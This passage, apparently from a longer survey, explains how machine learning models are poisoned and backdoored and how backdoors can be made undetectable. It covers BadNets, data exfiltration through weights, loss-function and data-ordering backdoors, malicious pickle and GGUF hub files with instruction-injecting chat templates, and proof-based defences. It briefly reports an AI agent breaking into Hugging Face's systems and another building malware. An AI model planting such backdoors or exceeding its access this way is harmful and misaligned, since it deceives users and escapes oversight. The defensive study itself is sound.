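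Another of their experiments shows how much can depend on a hyperparameter. An intrusion detector learns how often each byte value occurs in normal network packets. The attacker takes packets from a planned intrusion, shuffles their bytes to make them harmless, and sends them while the detector is collecting training data. The shuffled packets have the same byte frequencies as the real intrusion, so the detector learns to treat those frequencies as normal.

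The hyperparameter γ controls how closely the detector fits individual training points. Without an attack, a γ of 0.5 worked slightly better than 0.01. Once about 1% of the training data came from the attacker, 0.5 performed worse than 0.01, which barely changed in performance until the attacker's share passed 30%. Biggio and colleagues conclude that the designer should choose 0.01. A dishonest designer could choose 0.5 and justify it by its better results on clean data.

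Their method cannot represent some ways of tampering with a classifier, such as editing its weights after training. It generates a training set and a test set as they would look under attack, trains the classifier on the first, and measures its performance on the second. Editing the weights changes neither set, so it would not show up in the evaluation.

### Was it a mistake to leave out the trainer?

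Assuming an honest trainer was mostly a reasonable way to limit scope for the systems these researchers studied. An organization that trained its own small filter had more to fear from outsiders who could send it data, and the dictionary attack showed how much harm they could do. But the assumption could fail even there, because a dishonest employee could have changed the settings or the finished filter.

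The papers are easier to fault for not saying that their analysis applied only to people who trained their own models or had good reason to trust whoever did. Barreno and colleagues asked in general terms whether machine learning can be secure, and mentioned uses as varied as web services and virus detection. Biggio, Fumera and Roli wrote that their model of the adversary can define any attack scenario. The Berkeley group knew about shared classifiers by 2006, and by 2011 it knew that people might train models in the cloud, so it could have stated the limit.

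## What can a hired trainer do that a data poisoner cannot?

A data poisoner can only supply training examples. A hired trainer can also read the client's private data, write the training code, choose the random numbers and the order of the examples, and edit the finished weights. The client usually tests only the finished model's accuracy, which reveals very little about these choices.

Outsourcing became attractive when training became expensive. A deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple calculations, could take weeks to train on many processors. Two days before the 2017 submission deadline for NIPS, the largest machine learning conference, the price of an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors reached its maximum of $144 an hour. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) took this as a sign that many researchers were renting machines for training.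 They thought the trusted-learner assumption had been sensible while models were cheap to train, but their own attacker is the hired trainer, who can change the training algorithm freely.

### A backdoor that passes the client's test

In the BadNets scenario, the client sends the trainer a training set and the network's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers. The trainer returns the weights, and the client accepts the network if it is accurate enough on test examples that the trainer has never seen. The trainer can do anything that leaves the architecture unchanged, including setting the weights by hand.

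Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits. An honestly trained network misread 0.50% of them. They trained a second network to read each digit as the next one up whenever a small trigger appeared in the bottom right corner of the image. This network misread 0.48% of digits without the trigger and gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of images with the trigger.

They then used 8,612 images of US traffic signs and a network that sorts signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger, a sticker the size of a Post-it note, made the network mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.

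| Trigger | Accuracy on normal signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The trigger also worked outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photo a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

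The client's test misses the backdoor because ordinary images don't contain the sticker, so collecting more of them doesn't help. The client could put stickers on the test images, but would have to guess which sticker the attacker chose.

The bomb backdoor lowered accuracy on normal speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%. A client could notice this drop by comparing the network with an honestly trained one, but a client who already had such a network wouldn't need to hire a trainer.

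Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors mainly by poisoning the data, so their experiments are weaker evidence of the trainer's extra powers than the scenario suggests. They added copies of training images with the trigger and a wrong label, and in the digit experiments this worked when such images made up only 10% of the training set. They sometimes also had to change the learning rate or the number of examples per training step. An outsider who got the same mislabelled images into the training set could probably have done much of this. Other researchers have studied attacks that require some control over the training itself.

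### Training code that memorizes private data

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) considers an attacker who wants to steal the training data. The attacker supplies training code, and the client runs it on a secure machine that releases only the finished model. The attacker sees neither the data nor the training, but later gets access to the model, for example because the client publishes it.

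The simplest method hides data in the weights. The code trains the model normally, then compresses and encrypts part of the training data and writes it into the last bits of each weight. Each weight in these experiments was a 32-bit number whose last 18 to 22 bits hardly affected the predictions. A text classifier with 2.6 million weights could therefore hold about 57 million bits of stolen data, or 70% of its training set. Its accuracy went from 80.58% to 80.60%.

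A client could destroy this data by rounding the weights, but another method hides each bit in a weight's sign, which survives rounding. A positive weight stands for 1 and a negative weight for 0. During training, the code adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimize:

(λ / n) × Σ max(0, −θᵢsᵢ), summed over all n weights

Here θᵢ is a weight, sᵢ is the secret bit it should carry (+1 or −1), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when every weight has the right sign. It looks like ordinary regularization to the client. In a network that classified faces by gender, the attacker could read training photos from the signs of the weights with an average error of 0.15 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the network's accuracy did not fall.

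Song and colleagues also designed an attack for an attacker who can only query the model and see its outputs. The code adds artificial images to the training set, with labels that encode the private data. The network memorizes these labels, and the attacker later generates the same images, submits them to the model, and reads the labels it returns. The gender classifier has two possible outputs, so each query yields one bit, and a 50 × 50 photo stored at four bits per pixel takes 10,000 queries. With 170,000 artificial images, the attacker recovered 17 recognizable faces, while the classifier's accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

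This last attack changes only the training data, but an ordinary data poisoner could not carry it out, because the labels have to encode private photos that the poisoner has never seen. The attacker's code can read the photos because it runs on the client's machine.

### A backdoor in the loss calculation

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without supplying the whole training program. During training, a small piece of code calculates the loss on the current batch of examples, and the rest of the program adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) assumes an attacker who has tampered with only the loss calculation, for instance in an open-source library. The attacker never sees the training data or the finished model and cannot watch the code run.

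For some or all batches, the malicious code makes copies of the examples, adds the trigger, gives them the attacker's labels and calculates a second loss. It returns a mixture of the two:

loss = α₀ × (loss on the normal task) + α₁ × (loss on the backdoor task)

A bad choice of α₀ and α₁ would ruin the model's performance on one of the tasks. The attacker cannot tune them in advance without knowing the data or the model, so the code sets them during training. It computes the gradient of each loss, then picks the mixture that makes the combined gradient as small as possible. This is a standard method for training one model on conflicting tasks.

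| Normal task | Trigger | Accuracy on normal task, without and with the attack | Accuracy on backdoor task, without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects (full training) | Nine-pixel pattern | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
| Recognizing objects (fine-tuning) | One pixel | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| Counting faces | One pixel | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive | The name "Ed Wood" | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

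In the object recognition tests, the backdoor made the network label any image containing the trigger as a hen. Another backdoor switched a network from counting faces to identifying four particular people. Any review that mentioned the director Ed Wood would set off the review backdoor, so an attacker did not need to apply the trigger.

This attack can work against an organization that trains its own model on its own machines with trustworthy data. The Berkeley group's RONI defence would not detect it, because the training data are clean. Like Thompson's compiler, the library passes the attacker's changes on to whatever people build with it.

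The attack leaves some evidence because it slows training and uses more memory, although the attacker can limit both effects by tampering with only a tenth of the batches. Anyone who reads the code carefully could also find the attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report that the tests supplied with three popular libraries checked only the format of the loss, not its value.

### The order of the examples

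In the Berkeley group's game, training was a neutral move because nobody had a choice to make. Training a neural network usually does involve a choice. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which shuffles the training examples, divides them into batches and adjusts the weights after each batch, so a person or a piece of software has to choose the order of the examples.

A made-up model with one weight shows why the order of training examples matters. The weight starts at 0.5. Example A moves it halfway towards 0, and example B moves it halfway towards 1. If A comes first, the weight moves to 0.25 and then to 0.625. If B comes first, it moves to 0.75 and then to 0.375.

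Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, give the general formula. Let θ be the weights at the start of a pass through N batches, η the learning rate and Lⱼ the loss on batch j. The weights at the end are

θ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ) + η² Σⱼ Σₖ﹤ⱼ ∇²Lⱼ(θ) ∇Lₖ(θ) + smaller terms

The first sum adds up each batch's contribution, so it is the same in any order. The double sum pairs each batch with the batches before it, so an attacker can change it by reordering the batches.

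The attacker operates between the stored data and the training program, for instance in the software that loads the examples. While the first pass over the data runs normally, the attacker trains a small substitute model on the same data. The attacker then ranks the examples by how badly the substitute does on them and feeds them to the real model in a harmful order, such as easiest first.

Changing only the order of the batches reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. When the attacker also regrouped the examples into different batches, accuracy in most later passes was close to that of random guessing. On a dataset of news articles, reordering the batches had almost no effect, but regrouping the examples usually did a lot of damage.

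A client's accuracy test would catch this kind of sabotage, but not the backdoor that Shumailov and colleagues planted using only unaltered, correctly labelled images. The attacker calculates how a batch of images with the trigger and the wrong label would change the model's weights. They then search the real training set for a batch of ordinary images that would change them in nearly the same way, and train the model on that batch instead.

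The results depended heavily on the trigger. With a flag-like pattern covering 30% of the image, the backdoor worked on 91% of images when the attacker could see the model and 56% when they could not. With a pattern of white lines, it worked on 34% and 18% respectively, compared with about 10% by chance. Results also varied widely between target classes.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker may repeat some images and leave others out, as well as reordering them. A client could in principle detect this by recording how often the program used each example, but that would not catch an attacker who used every example once per pass in a harmful order.

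### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A better test might still detect the backdoors described so far. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a trainer can plant a backdoor that provably evades every practical test. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, and for a fee it tells applicants how to change a few minor digits in their application so that the model approves it.

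A backdoor in their definition consists of two procedures. One produces the model and the key, and the other uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

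How much undetectability guarantees depends on what the tester can see. A tester with query access can only send inputs to the model and look at the answers, while one with full access also has the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that a tester with full access can also run every query test, so a backdoor that stays undetectable under full access has the stronger guarantee.

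For query access, Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The trainer adds a signature checker to the model, which treats each input as a message followed by a possible signature. In the loan example, the minor digits could hold the signature. The checker overrides the model's answer only when the signature is valid.

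A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to see any difference between the backdoored model and a clean one. Reading the weights would not help the tester find an input that triggers the backdoor, though it might reveal the signature checker, which this method is not designed to hide. Someone who has seen several doctored applications still cannot produce a new one.

The full-access result covers a simpler kind of model, which uses random Fourier features. It classifies an input x by the sign of

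Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The trainer draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random and leaves them fixed, so training only has to find the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector k and draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, so that every gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a wave. This flips the sign of each cosine and therefore of the sum, which changes "reject" to "approve".

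Everything else about the training is honest. The trainer can run the agreed algorithm on the client's data and even show the client the random numbers afterwards. To tell these numbers from honestly drawn ones, the client would have to solve the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. This is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Encryption designed to resist quantum computers also relies on the difficulty of these problems. However, anyone who sees an application before and after the change can obtain k by subtracting one from the other.

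| Method | What the tester can see | Models covered | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Answers to queries | Any classifier | Inverting some easily computed function |
| Tampered Fourier features | Weights and training data | Networks with one layer of random cosine features | Finding short vectors in lattices |
| Tampered ReLU features | Weights and training data | Networks with one layer of random ReLU units | Finding a hidden sparse pattern in random data (sparse PCA) |

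(A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.)

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is too broad if the client has the weights, because the proofs for that case cover only two kinds of shallow network with random features. Training normally changes all of a deep network's weights over many rounds, and the proofs do not show that a backdoor planted in the initial random numbers would survive this.

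According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Kalavasis and colleagues later planted undetectable backdoors in arbitrary neural networks and language models, but they relied on indistinguishability obfuscation, a still impractical technique for making programs that do the same thing look alike. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to pre-trained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger guarantee, which holds however much computing power the tester has.

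### Asking the trainer for proof

If the client cannot detect tampering in the finished model, they could ask the trainer to prove that the training was honest. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a way to do this with fairly little computation. The trainer saves the weights at intervals and records the examples and settings used in between. The client then repeats some of the steps to check that they lead from one saved set of weights to the next.

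Repeating a step on different hardware gives slightly different weights, so the client has to tolerate small discrepancies. Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker could exploit this tolerance to forge a record with less computation than training takes. Even a genuine record would not expose a trainer who tampered only with the initial random numbers, because every later step would still check out.

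Zero-knowledge proofs are much harder to forge. A trainer can use one to convince the client that a computation followed an agreed program, without revealing its private data. The client can check the proof quickly, but producing it takes a lot of computing. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lists proving times for earlier systems. Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an image network. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take about ten days. DPproof took 100 hours to prove a privacy-preserving training run on a small image dataset.

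Training is faster to prove when the trainer changes only a small part of a model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers LoRA, which leaves a language model's original weights alone and trains small additional matrices. Proving one step took 16.8 seconds with matrices of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds with rank 16. At those rates, a single machine proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours for rank 8 and 87 hours for rank 16. A laptop checked a combined proof for 10,000 steps in 0.13 seconds. The proof covers only the fine-tuning, so it would not reveal a backdoor already in the original weights.

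*zkLLMPoT* reports certifying a much larger model in less time than earlier systems needed to prove one training step of a much smaller one. The comparison is loose because it is between a certificate for the outcome of training and proofs of single steps, and every system used its own model and dataset. The benchmarks also ran on synthetic numbers instead of real training data, so they are weak evidence of how much time and computation it would take to prove a large training run from start to finish.

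Even a free proof would protect the client only against departures from the program and data they had agreed to.

| What the trainer does | Would a proof of correct training expose it? |
|---|---|
| Adds mislabelled images | Yes, if the proof ties training to the client's dataset |
| Edits the weights after training | Yes |
| Uses a library with a malicious loss calculation | No, if the agreed program includes that library |
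| Picks a harmful order for the examples | Only if the proof also covers the order |
| Picks the initial random numbers to plant a backdoor | Only if the proof also covers how the trainer drew them |

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with the random numbers. The client can supply them, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them together, which works if at least one server is honest. A bigger problem is that many clients hire a trainer for its expertise. These clients cannot specify the right program in advance, so they have nothing to check the proof against.

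### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The client might instead try to break any backdoor in the model, for example by training it a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can prepare for this by rewriting any network so that it gives the same answers but further training by gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. The rewritten network has one extra layer and is modestly larger. A client who hoped to improve the model would probably notice that nothing changed, but the backdoor would survive.

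They also analysed smoothing, in which the client runs the model on several slightly altered copies of an input and averages the answers. This can cancel a trigger that changes the input less than the alterations do, but an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can choose a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) add in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an attacker targeting one particular input can corrupt the model's answers for everything near it, so their average is wrong too.

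Their own method avoids asking the model about the suspicious input or its neighbours. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for 7 + 60, which is 67, and 5 − 60, which is 45. The user then asks for 67 + 45 and gets 12. There is at most a 45% chance that any of the three answers is wrong, so the result is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, and the user never has to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

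The 2024 paper applies this to models that predict a number from n features, where the true answer is close to a linear function of them. For each input, the client picks two random points that lie on a straight line with it, chosen so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary input. The client gets the model's predictions for these two points and extrapolates linearly to estimate the answer for the original input. The client repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. The model never receives the original input, so a trigger in that input has no effect.

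Except with negligible probability, the prediction is guaranteed to be within a chosen error δ of the prediction of a clean model that does not depend on the one the trainer supplied. The client needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with n, whereas learning a linear model from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n. The method must need less data than retraining, because a client with enough labelled data can always discard the suspicious model and train a new one.

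This method loses accuracy. For the client's prediction to be within δ of the truth, the supplied model must be within δ/(20n) of the truth on most inputs, where n is the number of features. With 100 features, the model's error can be at most 1/2,000 of the error allowed in the prediction. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version of the method loses less accuracy and also stops the attacker from pushing the average prediction up or down.

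Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have similar methods for polynomials and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. These methods let the client test with little effort whether the supplied model is accurate, but the client generally has to assume that the true answers have the required form. The correct label for a photo of a traffic sign is probably not close to any such simple function of its pixels, so these guarantees do not cover the networks in the BadNets experiments.

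## What can go wrong in a model downloaded from a public hub?

A downloaded model can run hostile code on the user's computer, or it can work normally but contain a backdoor. Safer file formats and careful loading prevent much of the hostile code. Backdoors are harder to deal with because they can survive the user's fine-tuning, and tests on ordinary inputs do not reveal them.

A model hub is a public site where anyone can upload and download trained models. The largest, Hugging Face, hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). A download usually includes the weights and a configuration file that describes the architecture, and sometimes includes Python code for building and loading the model. Users can run the model as is or fine-tune it on their own data.

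In the Berkeley group's game, an attacker could influence the filter f only through the training data. An attacker who uploads a model to a hub writes f directly, and the defender has no control until after the download. The uploader knows less than a hired trainer, because they have not seen the victim's data and cannot be sure who will use the model or for what. But they have no contract with the victim, and one upload can reach thousands of people.

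### Why loading a file can run code

Many models come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and a pickle file is in effect a small program that rebuilds the saved object. Some of its instructions import a function by name and call it. Python needs these instructions to rebuild complicated objects, but the function can be any that the user's computer has available, including one that runs system commands. An attacker can therefore write a file that takes over the computer as soon as someone loads it, even if the weights in the file are good.

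SafeTensors, a newer format, stores only a model's weights and a description of how to arrange them, so loading a file does not call functions chosen by the uploader.

Pickle is still common. *PickleFuzzer* cites an estimate that 80% of openly shared models used it in 2023. It also cites a study in which monthly downloads of pickle repositories on Hugging Face rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. *PickleBall* (2025) attributes pickle's continued use partly to PyTorch, the main framework for building models, whose users are familiar with the format. Converting a model to another format can also cause compatibility problems, and people who convert one often leave the old pickle file beside the new one.

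Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files and warns users about suspicious ones. A scanner can check a file's imports against a list of dangerous functions, but *PickleBall* describes one model that calls functions the scanners miss and another that reaches forbidden functions indirectly. *DITTO* (2026) adds that the risk of an import depends on what the file has already done and how it then uses the function, which a list of names cannot capture.

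### How many hostile files researchers have found

*Models Are Codes* (2024) reports on MalHug, a scanner that ran for three months on a copy of Hugging Face maintained by the Chinese company Ant Group. Of the malicious models it found, 76 used pickle or a variant of it, and 15 used a feature of the Keras framework that lets a model include custom functions. *DITTO* collected the labels that Hugging Face's own scanners had given to pickle files in recent, popular repositories, which are the pages on the hub that hold each model's files.

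In November 2026, the security project Malspark ran the widest search. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that the search covered every public model repository on Hugging Face.

| Search | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| *Models Are Codes* | 705,991 repositories, of which 133,058 were empty | 91 malicious models and 9 malicious scripts for loading datasets |
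| *DITTO* | 8,859 pickle files with scan results | 21 labelled "unsafe", 2,998 "caution" and 5,840 "safe" |
| Malspark | 3,273,389 repositories, including 226,310 with GGUF files | 5 malicious repositories |

The numbers measure different things. MalHug found about one malicious model per 6,300 non-empty repositories. Malspark found five malicious repositories, or about one in 655,000, but all five contained GGUF files, a format for running language models on personal computers, and the scanner it released checks only that format. Among GGUF repositories, the rate is about one in 45,000. The labels in *DITTO* come from an automatic scan, so an "unsafe" file is not necessarily an attack. About a third of the files were labeled "caution", which leaves the user to decide.

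Hostile models seem to be rare on any of these counts. But the hub-wide average is a poor estimate of the risk to someone looking for a popular new model, because attackers imitate such models.

### Attacks that do not need pickle

Four cases from 2026 show how little a pickle scanner covers.

| Case | Where the attacker put the hostile part | What set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter, May | A separate loading script | The user followed the instructions and ran the script |
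| Fake Llama 3.2 model, November | Python files named in the configuration | The user loaded the model and allowed custom code |
| Two "uncensored" language models, November | A Windows program after the end of the weights | The user ran a command that appeared in the model's replies |
| Three copies of a Qwen3 model, November | Instructions added to the user's messages | An AI agent with access to a command line followed them |

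OpenAI released the real Privacy Filter in April 2026 to remove personal information from text. The attackers copied its description and uploaded their version under a similar name. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the script installed malware that collected data from web browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and other programs. The repository reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered the repository, judged these figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". They therefore do not show how many people ran the script.

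Some fake model repositories contain no model. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes fake repositories for the language model Qwen2 on Hugging Face that mined cryptocurrency. One of the most popular had no neural network in it.

In the Llama case, the attacker used a legitimate feature. A configuration file can direct the loading software to Python code in the same repository, which is useful for models with unusual architectures. If the user has turned on an option called trust_remote_code, that code runs before the software reads any weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent built the model and that the malware's first victim was the agent's own machine, 14 seconds after the upload. JFrog, which investigated, found no sign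 of other victims. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved on the same day, including one that contained no weights and had drawn no warning.

Refusing permission for custom code has not always stopped it from running. Zafran Security found flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month, that let a repository run code anyway. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* attributes the flaws to the library checking for custom code at one point and loading the code at another. In one case, an attacker could change the repository in the 0.3 seconds between the check and the load. Hugging Face fixed the flaws on 1 May 2026 by moving the check to the step that loads the code.

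The other two cases used the chat template, a short program that arranges the user's message and any standing instructions into the text that a language model reads. A GGUF file contains this template as well as the weights. An attacker who changes the template can add instructions that the user never sees, without changing the weights. Pillar Security (2025) warned about this in a July press release, which claimed that attackers could also display a clean template on the hub's page while the file contained a different one. Pillar Security sells products against such attacks, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but the cases of November 2026 support the basic warning. When it reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, both companies left it to users to vet what they download.

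The "uncensored" models appeared on 22 and 24 November 2026. On 26 November, their uploader rewrote the templates so that every reply began with a command. Running the command extracted the Windows program from the end of the model file and started it. Software for running GGUF models ignores anything after the last weight, so the models answered normally, and antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files in Malspark's tests. The five repositories had 2,428 downloads in total when Malspark published its findings. Faisal points out that this is an upper limit on the number of people affected, and the attack also required them to run the command. The templates changed two days after the second upload, which is a reason to keep using a version that one has already checked.

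SafeTensors would have kept the Windows program out of the weights file, because the format does not allow extra data at the end. It would not have stopped the malicious templates. 黃 (2026) reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that models in that format still depend on separate configuration files, which an attacker can alter.

### What a signature proves

A user can also check where a file came from if its publisher has digitally signed it. If OpenAI had signed the real Privacy Filter, users who looked for that signature would have noticed that the copy lacked it.

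A signature proves who published a model, but the model can still contain a backdoor. The publisher may be dishonest, or may have signed the model without knowing about the backdoor. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) make a similar point in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* about checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. Users who verify a checksum still have to trust whoever published the weights.

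Anyone who downloads a model also has to trust the hub to deliver what the publisher uploaded. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent under test broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, using a malicious dataset that ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder altered any public model. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), rules out any effect on customers' models.

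### Backdoors that survive the user's fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a downloaded model changes its weights, so it might erase a backdoor. Kurita and colleagues tested this on BERT, a language model commonly fine-tuned to classify text. Their attacker publishes poisoned weights, and the victim trains all of them further on clean, correctly labelled examples. The attacker does not control this training or know its settings. The triggers were rare strings such as "cf", and the attacker aimed to make the fine-tuned model classify any negative film review containing a trigger as positive.

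Let L_P measure how badly the model follows the backdoor and L_FT how badly it does the victim's task. One step of fine-tuning with learning rate η changes L_P by about

−η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT

The product at the end is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. In that case, the step that improves the model at the victim's task strengthens the backdoor too. If the product is negative, the step weakens the backdoor. For example, gradients of (1, 2) and (3, −2) have a product of −1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the backdoor loss rises by about 0.1. The attacker therefore looks for weights that minimize

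L_P + λ max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The second term penalizes weights at which fine-tuning would weaken the backdoor. The attacker needs some data to estimate L_FT, but can use a public dataset for a similar task instead of the victim's.

Kurita and colleagues combined this with a change to how the model represents the trigger words. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. Before the poisoning, they replaced the numbers for "cf" with the average of the numbers for ten words typical of positive reviews. The victim's training data hardly ever contain "cf", so fine-tuning leaves its numbers almost unchanged.

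| Attacker's method | Data available to the attacker | Negative reviews flipped by the trigger | Accuracy without the trigger | Reviews flipped after more aggressive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 4.2% | 92.9% | 6.3% |
| Ordinary backdoor training | The victim's dataset | 100% | 91.5% | 39.5% |
| Ordinary backdoor training | Other film reviews | 14.5% | 83.1% | 10.3% |
| Full method | The victim's dataset | 100% | 92.3% | 63.1% |
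| Full method | Other film reviews | 100% | 92.2% | 52.8% |

The last column is for a victim who fine-tuned with smaller batches and a learning rate two and a half times as high. These settings weakened the backdoor considerably, but they also lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy by two percentage points. The full method still flipped the model's classification of more than half the reviews, so a user can't assume that fine-tuning has removed a backdoor.

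The attack worked less well on spam, the problem that the early frameworks were meant to address. When the attacker had the victim's dataset and put 30 trigger words in each message, the full method got 57.8% of spam classified as legitimate. The filter's F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, fell only from 99.0 to 98.8. When the attacker didn't have the dataset, the F1 score dropped to 68.8, too low for any user to keep the filter. Kurita and colleagues suspect that a trigger can hardly outweigh the many strong clues in spam.

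The trigger does not have to be a nonsense word. When the triggers were the names of five technology companies, every negative review that mentioned one was classified as positive, and accuracy on other reviews was 92%. A company could poison a model this way to make its reputation look better.

They also proposed a way to find such triggers. The user adds each word in the model's vocabulary to sample texts and records how often the model's answer changes. A rare word that changes nearly every answer is suspicious. This test exposed the triggers in the film review model, but was less clear for the spam filter, where the backdoor was weaker. It would probably miss a trigger that requires several words together. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) uses triggers of that kind and places the backdoor in the model's first layers, because fine-tuning tends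 to erase it from the higher ones.

### A backdoor that the victim completes

People who adapt a downloaded image model often copy its layers, replace the last one with a new layer for their own categories, and train only the final layer or two, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) used this practice to plant a backdoor for a category that the downloaded model does not yet have.

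Suppose an attacker wants a company's door camera to mistake them for a particular employee. They start with a public model that recognizes celebrities and collect a few photos of the employee. They choose a small pattern and adjust the model's early layers so that any face with the pattern produces nearly the same internal numbers as the employee's face. They then restore the original last layer and publish the model, which still recognizes only celebrities. No test of its answers can reveal a backdoor for the employee, because the employee is not among the possible answers. When the company adds its staff as categories and trains the last layers, the model learns to connect those internal numbers with the employee's name, and the attacker can use the pattern to pass as the employee.

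| Task of the adapted model | Images with the pattern assigned to the target | Accuracy with a poisoned starting model | Accuracy with a clean starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The face model lost more than five percentage points of accuracy, although Yao and colleagues call the accuracies comparable. A user could notice this loss only by also adapting a clean model. In these tests, the attacker had up to 50 images of the target, taken from the same source as the victim's training images. With a single image, the attack's success rate ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces.

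The attack depends on the victim leaving the poisoned layers frozen. The attacker can encourage this, because whoever publishes a model usually recommends which layers to freeze. Yao and colleagues tested four defences, and only training more of the layers disrupted the backdoor, though it may reduce accuracy. This defence may not remove other kinds of backdoor. Kurita and colleagues tested a different attack, on a language model, and the backdoor survived even when the victim trained every layer.

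### Changes that tests before use can miss

An attacker who has a model's weights can plant a backdoor without poisoning any training data. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin did this by editing a network's weights by hand. In principle, an attacker can find units that matter little for ordinary inputs, make them respond to a trigger, and strengthen their connection to the answer the attacker has chosen.

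Bober-Irizar and colleagues showed that the architecture can contain a backdoor too. The architecture specifies which calculations the network performs, and an attacker can add a path that reacts to a trigger without relying on any trained weight. Discarding the downloaded weights and retraining from scratch on clean data would remove a backdoor from the weights but leave one in the architecture. Reading the code, or using an independent version of a standard architecture, is a better defence against a backdoor in the architecture.

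An attacker can also exploit quantization, which rounds a model's weights to a small number of levels so that it fits on a cheaper computer. If the levels are 0.25 apart, for example, weights of 0.13 and 0.37 both become 0.25. The attacker first produces a model that is harmful after rounding, then adjusts the unrounded weights so that the full-precision model behaves well, keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same level. Egashira and colleagues built language models that turn harmful only after quantization. Tests of the full-precision version can therefore miss harmful behavior in the rounded one.

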